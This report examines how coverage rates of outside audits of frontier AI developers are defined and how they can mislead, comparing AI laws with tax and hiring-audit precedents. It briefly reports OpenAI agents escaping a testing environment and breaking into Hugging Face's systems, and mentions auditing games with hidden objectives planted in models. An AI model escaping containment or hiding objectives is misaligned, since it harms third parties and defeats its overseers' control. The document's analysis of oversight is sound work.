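# Measuring the coverage and depth of AI developer audits

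## What does an audit coverage figure measure, and what does it leave out?

An audit coverage figure is the share of a group of organisations that an oversight body examined in a given period. Regulators of taxpayers, factories and investment firms have long published such figures. The question of coverage now arises for frontier AI developers, which develop AI models at or near the most capable level (each law draws that line differently). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had no more access to these companies' systems than an ordinary user has. By November 2026 two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Once such examinations become common, somebody will publish the percentage of developers examined.

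A coverage figure takes only simple division to calculate, but it is hard to interpret, mostly because "examined" can mean a week spent questioning a chatbot or a year spent among a company's engineers.

### Who examines a developer, and how

Regulators examine developers under legal powers, while government institutes usually work by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Private companies and non-profit organisations also examine developers, mostly under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues would have these private bodies do most of the work, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists and to keep up with new models. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones,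 much as they do in financial auditing. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that might do this auditing, so they have a stake in the proposal, though they also want a public body to police the auditors.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims by a qualified party outside the developer. An evaluation is a test that measures properties of a model or system, such as a set of a few hundred virology questions with a scoring key. It may form part of an audit but is not one by itself. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of evaluations, makes a similar distinction. It describes an evaluation as the assessment run on the model during an audit, with design, execution and publication stages. An auditor may also look into matters that no test of a model would reveal, for example by reading incident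 records, interviewing staff about who can delay a release, or checking that the tested model is the one customers use.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, uses "audit" more loosely and allows developers to audit their own models. Counting self-audits would make a coverage figure uninformative, because frontier developers routinely test what they build and the rate would start near 100%. A developer's own testing is still useful. Some developers claim that they know their models well enough to get better performance out of them than an outsider could, which matters because an auditor who fails to elicit a dangerous capability will miss it. But a company that tests its own product has a commercial reason to find it safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add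 that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, which would be a problem even in a company with perfect motives. An auditor can use the developer's results as evidence and repeat a sample of the tests to check them, but copying the results into a report is not an audit.

An outside organisation can take part in a test without examining the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three published joint testing exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document records Kenya running a model. Kenya's institute could truthfully report that it had helped to test the models, but that would be weak grounds for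 counting their developers as examined. If all ten member institutes did so, a single exercise would enter ten separate counts. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. A body that wants a defensible count could reasonably apply this criterion before counting a developer as examined.

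### The coverage rate

The coverage rate is the number of developers examined in a period divided by the audit population, which is all the developers an oversight body could or should examine:

coverage rate = developers examined in the period ÷ developers in the audit population

If the population is ten developers and the body examines four in a year, the coverage rate for that year is 40%. The rate also depends on the period chosen. A body that examines two of ten developers each year, without repeating any, has an annual coverage rate of 20% and a five-year rate of 100%. Both rates are correct, so a press office can publicise whichever looks better.

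Public-sector auditors use official measures of this type. SIGMA, a joint initiative of the OECD and the European Union, assesses public administrations. Its indicator *Coverage of mandate by external audit* scores the percentage of mandatory audits that a country's national audit office carried out. To earn all three points, the office must carry out 100% of them and report the results to those who govern the audited bodies. Carrying out between 75% and 99.99% earns two points. SIGMA's denominator is a list of audits that the law already requires, whereas an overseer of AI developers must first draw up its own list and then decide what a developer has to undergo to count as audited.

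A coverage rate counts each developer as either examined or not, so it does not show how the examination went. It is also a poor basis for guessing about developers that were not examined. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) makes this point about regulators' inspections of audit firms. Regulators pick the cases that look most likely to have problems, so the inspected cases may not resemble the average one, yet commentators still quote the rate of findings as a rate of failure. Voluntary examination of AI developers may create the opposite bias, since a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

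### Scope, depth, effort and frequency

Four properties of an audit can change greatly without affecting the coverage rate. Most of the examples come from the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026.

Scope is the set of systems, activities and risks that an audit sets out to examine. Anthropic has SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, Anthropic has also given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. A count of audited developers would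 not reflect this difference in scope, because it would include Anthropic whether it had brought in SecureBio alone or METR as well.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The four assessments differ in scope, but together they add only one developer to the numerator of the coverage figure. As ITPro describes them, none covers the theft of model weights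 (the learned numbers that make up a model), although information security is among the four risk areas that Brundage and colleagues think frontier audits should address.

The same paper uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the error that a narrow scope can lead to. A frontier developer has many systems, including unreleased research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly conclude that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier system goes unexamined. This finding is misleading only when someone applies it to the whole company, and a coverage rate encourages that reading because its unit is the company.

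Depth is how thoroughly an audit examines what is in scope, and it depends on access, methods, evidence and effort. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game, an exercise in which researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and ask teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model through its ordinary programming interface did not. Both teams examined the same model for the same thing, so a tally would count each as one examination.

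Goyal and colleagues found evidence that the depth of an audit depends on more than access. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor in three tasks, and varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. When the task was to estimate a fairness gap (the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people), more queries and more capacity helped more than seeing the model's internals. When the task was to catch a developer who reports the model's answer to some other input in place of the real one, access was decisive. These were simulations, and in both of these tasks the audited models were small classifiers that the researchers had made themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier developer. But it is probably true more generally that an audit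 with modest access can be deep enough for one question and too shallow for another. For this reason, auditors in other fields attach an assurance level to their conclusions, to state how much confidence each conclusion deserves and which assumptions they left untested.

Audit effort is the staff time spent on an audit, in hours or person-days. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days on site. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved in the breach. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards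 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 500 person-days, well over twenty times as much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a third arrangement, lasting six weeks. Any one of the three would be enough to count OpenAI as audited in a coverage rate for 2026.

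Staff time is an imperfect measure. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below a human researcher's. Staff hours would not include that work, and there is no agreed rate for converting it into hours. A long audit can also be shallow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture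 on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise concedes that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, two audits with the same number of hours may therefore differ greatly in what the assessors could examine and report.

Frequency is how often a developer is examined within a period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's risk reports over the past year. One review would have produced the same annual coverage. The timing of examinations also matters. External testers used to receive the final version of a model shortly before its public release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation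 for a living and can be expected to recommend it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test just before release comes too late for anything the model did inside the company beforehand.

After an audit ends, developers keep changing the filters, tools and instructions that surround a model, sometimes without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. A coverage rate of 100% for a calendar year may include findings that were out of date for most of that year.

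### Ten developers over two years

Suppose an oversight body is responsible for ten developers. In year 1 it examines four of them and spends 2,000 hours on each. In year 2 it examines eight and spends 500 hours on each.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the audit population | 10 | 10 |
| Developers examined | 4 | 8 |
| Coverage rate | 40% | 80% |
| Hours per examined developer | 2,000 | 500 |
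| Total hours | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours per developer in the population | 800 | 400 |

Coverage doubles while the total effort halves. The body could put "coverage up from 40% to 80%" at the top of its annual report, and the sentence would be true. The figures fit together by a simple identity:

hours per developer in the population = coverage rate × hours per examined developer

Coverage multiplied by hours per audited developer is 0.4 × 2,000 = 800 in year 1 and 0.8 × 500 = 400 in year 2. If total staff time is fixed, raising coverage reduces the hours spent on each audited developer. The body could have reached 100% coverage in year 2 with the same 4,000 hours by spending 400 on every developer, but the coverage rate would not show that it had shortened each audit to do so.

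The count also gives every developer equal weight. Weighted coverage instead counts each developer in proportion to a stated quantity, such as computing power. Suppose the four developers examined in year 1 hold 80% of the ten developers' combined computing power, including 50% held by the two largest. In year 2 the body leaves out those two and examines the other eight. The plain rate rises from 40% to 80%, while coverage weighted by computing power falls from 80% to 50%.

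Weighting of this kind has precedents in public finance. Oklahoma once set an annual target, recorded in a dataset called *Audit Coverage*, of auditing at least 85% of state and federal funds, regardless of how many agencies that involved. PEFA, an international framework for assessing how governments manage public money, measures the reach of internal audit by the revenue and spending of the bodies that have it. PEFA's *Dimension 26.1. Coverage of internal audit* gives the example of a country where internal audit operates in only three ministries, those of finance, health and agriculture, which collect 95% of revenue but account for 81% of expenditure. The same three ministries thus yield two weighted rates, and a plain count of ministries would yield a third, presumably much lower one. The coverage figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of weight. For AI developers, the possible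 weights include computing power, number of users and assessed risk, and there is no reason to expect them to produce the same figure.

Weighted coverage fixes only one fault of the plain count. It still ignores how much time each audit took, so it would be 80% in year 1 even if the body had spent a single afternoon on each of the four developers. One way to include time is to multiply each developer's share of computing power by the hours it received and add up the results. This gives 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 hours in year 1 and 0.5 × 500 = 250 in year 2, a fall of more than five-sixths. The result reflects changes in both weighted coverage and hours, but it has all the weaknesses of staff time as a measure of depth, and few readers would understand it without the table.

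Year 2 was not necessarily the worse year. Six of the eight developers audited in the second round had not been audited in the first, so by the end of year 2 the body had audited all ten at least once. An overseer who knew nothing about those six could reasonably have spent 500 hours on each, and might have learned more from that than from a second long audit of the largest two.

### What a plain count is good for

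A count of audited developers is easy to produce because it needs only a list of developers and a yes or no for each. A weighted figure also needs data that the developers may not want to release. Anthropic, for example, lists information about computing power as commercially sensitive. An oversight body that weighted its coverage by computing power would have to obtain this information, check it and decide how much to reveal.

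A count is also hard to dispute, provided that the body defines in advance what qualifies as an examination, because auditors either examined a given company in 2026 or they did not. By contrast, people can argue at length about whether to weight companies by users or computing power, or whether 500 hours was enough.

A coverage figure is most useful for showing which developers have never been examined. Third-party assessment of frontier developers is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues found it concentrated among a few companies. They worry that partial participation burdens responsible developers with the costs and leaves the public exposed to the weakest ones. Weighting can hide these gaps. In year 1 of the example, weighted coverage is 80%, but six of the ten developers have had no visit, and a small developer's model can be stolen too. The names of the developers are therefore more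 useful than the percentage. In year 2, the unweighted rate is 80%, but the two developers not covered are the two largest.

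## Which developers belong in the denominator?

To identify the developers it has never examined, an overseer needs a list of developers and a rule for who belongs on it. Laws, bills and voluntary accords now contain several such rules, which differ so much that the same four audits could produce a coverage rate of 20% under one rule and 75% under another.

### Computing power, money and capability

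Most of the rules start with the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications by a chip). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

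Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure dangerous abilities. But training methods keep improving, so developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, and increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, speeds this up. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act whose definition included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, apparently to address this problem. The definition IRMI gives for the version taking effect in 2027 relies on the 10²⁶ threshold.

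The EU's threshold is easier to correct because it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

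Some rules add a test of company size. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes its audit duty only on "large" frontier developers. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. SB 53 has the same revenue test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "large" developers are those that have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.

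These two tests can give opposite results for the same company. A laboratory that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would be exempt from the Illinois audit, but the federal bill would cover it. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would have to undergo the Illinois audit but not the federal one.

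Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition is closest to what an overseer cares about, and it includes efficient models however little computing went into them. But the ranking depends on which tests are used and on whether the best unreleased models count as the state of the art. A developer that leads the field today but releases nothing new can also drop out of the population once its model is more than a year behind, even if just as many people still use it.

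The EU's approach looks like the most durable of these rules for defining an audit population. It combines a threshold that developers can check in advance with a power to add models that fall below it, though someone at the Commission still has to notice those models.

### What each instrument requires

The instruments also differ on what counts as an outside examination, so a coverage rate based on one of them uses that instrument's standard for what counts as an audit as well as its list of developers.

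| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who is covered | Outside examination | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model; no fixed interval | List of models with systemic risk |
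| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Providers that sign it | Outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; large ones must register | None required | List of registered large developers |
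| Illinois SB 315 | Law; registration from 2027, audits from 2028 | Audits apply above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance audit every year | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Companies that choose to take part | Voluntary assessment | Registry of auditors |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Six signatories | Outside auditor or evaluator; no interval set | No duty to publish audit reports |
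| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Yearly audit for large developers; reports at least every six months on very large ones | Redacted reports and a list of registered developers |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models themselves, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act sets no minimum number of these evaluations. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show that they comply with the Act, are also expected to use independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators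 and found none. An EU coverage rate could therefore count the providers whose models the AI Office has evaluated, or those that hired an outside evaluator. Counting the second group would probably give a much higher rate.

SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws on frontier developers that requires an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) note. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may require the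 auditor to read them on the developer's premises or take no notes.

The Illinois audit checks compliance. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a capability as dangerous, so it could set lax thresholds, follow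 them, and pass its audit.

The audit report must give the method, the nature of the information reviewed, the staff involved and a detailed assessment of internal controls, but it need not give the hours spent. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Readers could use these publications to count the Illinois audits, but might struggle to tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

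California's approach to outside examination is voluntary. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to Alston & Bird, requires no audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The registry could help an overseer decide which examinations to count, but it cannot supply the denominator because it lists auditors rather than the developers that should hire them.

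On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment. According to the National Law Review, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The Accord has no standards for who may audit, how they should test or what they should report, so almost any outside review would count towards a coverage rate based on it.

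The FRONTIER Act would create the most elaborate arrangement. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on July 23, 2026 as the latest action. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to report new models and serious incidents. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation.

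The verification organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the developer follows them. It would have access to staff, systems and documents, and would have to report any material limits on that access. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. A federal official could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

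If Congress passes the bill, Illinois's audits may never begin. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to preempt. The responsible official would review the federal thresholds at least every two years, taking account of gains in training efficiency, but could raise them but not lower them. The number of developers covered by the federal bill could therefore shrink but not easily grow. Better efficiency is usually a reason to lower a computing threshold, because developers can then build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the draft from which the bill descends had two categories of developer instead of three.

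### Four audits, five coverage rates

Many developers do not publish how much computing power they used for their models, so counts of developers above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations are uncertain and rely partly on outsiders' estimates. The most certain count of American frontier developers is the Accord's six signatories, but that count is based on signatures rather than on any threshold. Signatories also differ between agreements. Meta signed the Accord but declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. New York and Illinois will start publishing lists of registered large developers after their registration rules take effect in January 2027.

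Measured coverage depends heavily on which developers are counted. Suppose there are 20 developers and an overseer completes four audits in a year, three of established leaders and one of a newcomer.

| Group | Developers | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Behind the best model | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leaders | 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | $30 billion | 0–6 months | 3 |
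| Newcomers with rich investors | 3 | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $3 billion | 9 months | 1 |
| Wealthy company with a weak model | 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $5 billion | 18 months | 0 |
| Efficient open-weight developers | 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $800 million | 10 months | 0 |
| Smaller followers | 8 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $300 million | 20 months | 0 |

If all 20 developers offer their models in every jurisdiction, only the thresholds matter, and the same year's audit work gives five different coverage rates.

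| Rule | Developers in the population | Audits that count | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations (EU presumption) | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No more than a year behind (Brundage and colleagues) | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Above 10²⁶ operations (SB 53's basic line) | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue (Illinois) | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| "Very large" developers (FRONTIER Act) | 4 | 3 | 75% |

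The rule affects the numerator too. Under the last two definitions the newcomer is outside the population, so auditing it does not count toward the rate. If the overseer had audited the fourth established leader instead, the Illinois rate would have been 80% and the rate for very large developers 100%, and the other three rates would not have changed. An overseer judged on one of the narrow rates would have a reason not to audit newcomers.

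In populations this small, minor changes also move the rate a lot. With five developers, auditing one more adds 20 percentage points. If the unaudited very large developer merged with an audited one, the rate for that group would rise from 75% to 100% without any new audit. The date of the count matters for the same reason. Illinois tests revenue by calendar year, whereas the FRONTIER Act would retest revenue and spending on the first day of every month, so a developer could join the population in November and appear as unexamined in December. Anyone who publishes a rate needs to state the rule and the date on which the overseer applied it.

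### Developers that the rules leave out

Some developers drop out of the denominator because they sell little or nothing. SB 315 defines a frontier model by its training, so a model that never leaves the company still counts. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But a laboratory that is funded by investors and uses its best model only for its own research has no revenue. Unless it has a high-revenue affiliate, it is exempt from the Illinois audit and would be exempt from both kinds of examination in the FRONTIER Act, whatever its computing power. The EU Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, so a model that a developer uses only internally can fall outside them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include internal deployment, which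 makes sense given that the breach of Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's testing environment.

Some developers are also outside an overseer's jurisdiction. The Illinois registration rule applies to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a similar limit for New York. A foreign company with no American offices or customers may not be covered by either, even if its models are as capable as any in California. The developers that an overseer *could* examine therefore differ from those that it *should* examine. Leaving foreign developers out of the denominator gives a fair measure of how well the overseer does its job, but measuring how much of the world's frontier development has had outside scrutiny requires including them, which will lower the rate.

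Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not automatically exempt. The EU Act relieves some open models of paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk, and SB 315's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. Open-weight developers that are not covered tend to be those below the thresholds. A company that gives its models away may have trouble reaching $500 million in revenue, and an efficient training method can keep it below 10²⁶ operations. SB 315 adds together the computing for the original training run and for later modifications that "the developer" makes, but the wording leaves unclear whether a company that adds a little training to somebody else's frontier model must count the original total. Counting it could make the population very large, while leaving it out could allow a company to remove a model's safeguards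 without entering the denominator.

A denominator based on Illinois's definition of a large developer would add new companies late. Suppose a company trains a frontier model in January 2028 and its revenue passes $500 million in February. Illinois uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company first qualifies as large in January 2029 and doesn't have to hire an auditor until about April 1, some 14 months after its revenue passed $500 million. In the EU, by contrast, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or the provider knows that it will. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a year separates frontier models from the rest, so a 14-month delay could cover the whole period in which a new company's model is among the most capable.

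The last group consists of companies that decide for themselves that a rule does not apply to them. New York City has faced this problem for several years with its audit law for hiring software.

### New York City's unknown denominator

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit of those tools every year for race and gender bias, publish the audit report, and post a notice for job applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents and record what an ordinary applicant would experience. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

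These are 4.6% and 3.3% of the employers checked, but they are not compliance rates. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that only 18 of the 391 had complied, but the study could not determine how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers them, as the same article explains. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a tool is covered if its simplified output, such as a score, is the only or the most significant criterion in a selection, or if it overrides a human decision. An employer that uses a score but believes that its recruiters give more weight to interviews can conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no report is violating the law or is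 not covered by it.

The uncertainty can be put into a formula. If all 18 employers with reports used covered tools, then

share of covered employers with a published audit = 18 ÷ (391 × share of employers that use a covered tool)

If every employer in the sample used a covered tool, the compliance rate was 4.6%. If half did, it was 9.2%, and if one in ten did, it was 46%. If only the 18 did, it was 100%. The study's data fit all of these rates, so we can't tell from them whether the law was failing badly or working well. The numerator is somewhat uncertain too. According to PYMNTS, the researchers often found it difficult and slow to locate reports on company websites, so the students may have missed a few.

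Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public bias audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. The collection is valuable for studying what the audits contain, but nobody can calculate a coverage rate from either number without a list of employers that use covered tools.

The city could have drawn up a list but apparently did not. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the law's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144*, a guide from Bryq, a company that sells hiring software, the responsible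 city department relied on complaints to find violations. This was likely to miss employers that disclosed nothing, since an applicant who sees no notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. Some of those instances may involve the same company, and all were only potential violations. Bryq says that the department identified no violations, which may only mean that it did not treat the one issue as a violation. On either account, the department could truthfully have reported that it had reviewed 32 companies, even though that number had no known denominator and a second review of the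 same companies found many more potential problems.

Frontier developers should be easier to list than employers with hiring software. A training run of 10²⁶ operations requires so many specialised chips and so much electricity that few companies can carry one out, and outsiders have some chance of noticing. The new American registers could still repeat part of the city's mistake. New York State's register will list the large frontier developers "who have filed disclosure statements", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and the Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same phrase. A developer that calculates that its largest run stopped just short of the threshold, or that does not file, will be absent from the register and from any coverage rate based on it.

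The penalties are unlikely to persuade developers to file. Both states can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of Illinois's revenue threshold for a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would charge ten times as much. An overseer could also compare the register with independent estimates of computing power and publish the doubtful cases. Suppose it has audited three of five registered developers and cannot determine whether two others, both unaudited, belong on the register. The coverage rate is then between 43% and 60%.

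## How have coverage figures misled in other sectors?

New York City had no list of the employers that its hiring law covered. US regulators of taxpayers, investment advisers and mines have much better lists, as does the European Commission for the online platforms that EU law requires to be audited. Their coverage figures can still mislead, mainly because one figure can combine long and short examinations, or leave out a mine because the inspector found nobody there.

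### "Real" and "unreal" tax audits

In fiscal year 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducted just over a million traditional audits, equal to 0.7% of tax returns. It also contacted taxpayers about 8.5 million times in other ways to check or correct what they owed. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls these contacts "unreal" audits. In *"Real" vs. "Unreal" Audits and Why This Distinction Matters*, she argued that the IRS should count both kinds, which would have raised its coverage rate to more than 6%.

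In a "real" audit, the IRS uses its legal power to examine any books, records or data that may bear on whether a return is correct. It can do this by post, at an IRS office, or at the taxpayer's home or business. "Unreal" audits come from four narrower programmes for correcting arithmetic errors, matching returns against other documents, verifying identity and wages, and dealing with people who have not filed a return.

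The advocate complained that the published rate leaves out most of the IRS's checks on taxpayers. A letter demanding documents can feel like an audit to the person who receives it, whatever the IRS calls it. She also thought publishing the full number might deter cheating and help the IRS decide where to use its staff, but she cared more about legal rights. A taxpayer who disagrees with a "real" audit can generally take the dispute to the IRS's independent appeals office, and the law restricts repeat examinations. People in "unreal" audits often lack these protections, and they disproportionately have low or middle incomes.

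The IRS adopted none of her four recommendations. In its replies, published in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #4*, the IRS argued that audit coverage should include only contacts that meet the legal definition of an audit, which is an inspection of someone's accounts and financial information to verify the tax. It added that it already published case numbers for the document-matching and non-filer programmes, and a separate coverage rate for document matching. Many of the returns in the narrower programmes have only one discrepancy, so auditing them fully would burden taxpayers for little benefit, and audits are the IRS's most expensive method.

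The IRS had the better argument about the headline rate. The advocate accepted that correcting a simple arithmetic error should not count as a "real" audit, yet her combined figure gives such a correction the same weight as an inspection of a taxpayer's business records. The figure also counts contacts rather than returns. She criticised the IRS for sometimes requesting documents in an "unreal" audit and then nearly the same ones in a "real" audit, and her figure counts any such return twice. The share of returns that the IRS questioned in some way was therefore probably below the combined rate.

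She was right, though, that anyone who saw only the 0.7% would badly underestimate the chance of hearing from the IRS. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of contact, as the IRS partly did, avoids both problems. An overseer of AI developers could easily produce a similar jump in coverage. A script that puts the same few hundred questions to every publicly available model could reach most developers in about a day. If the overseer counted each run as an examination, its coverage rate would approach 100%.

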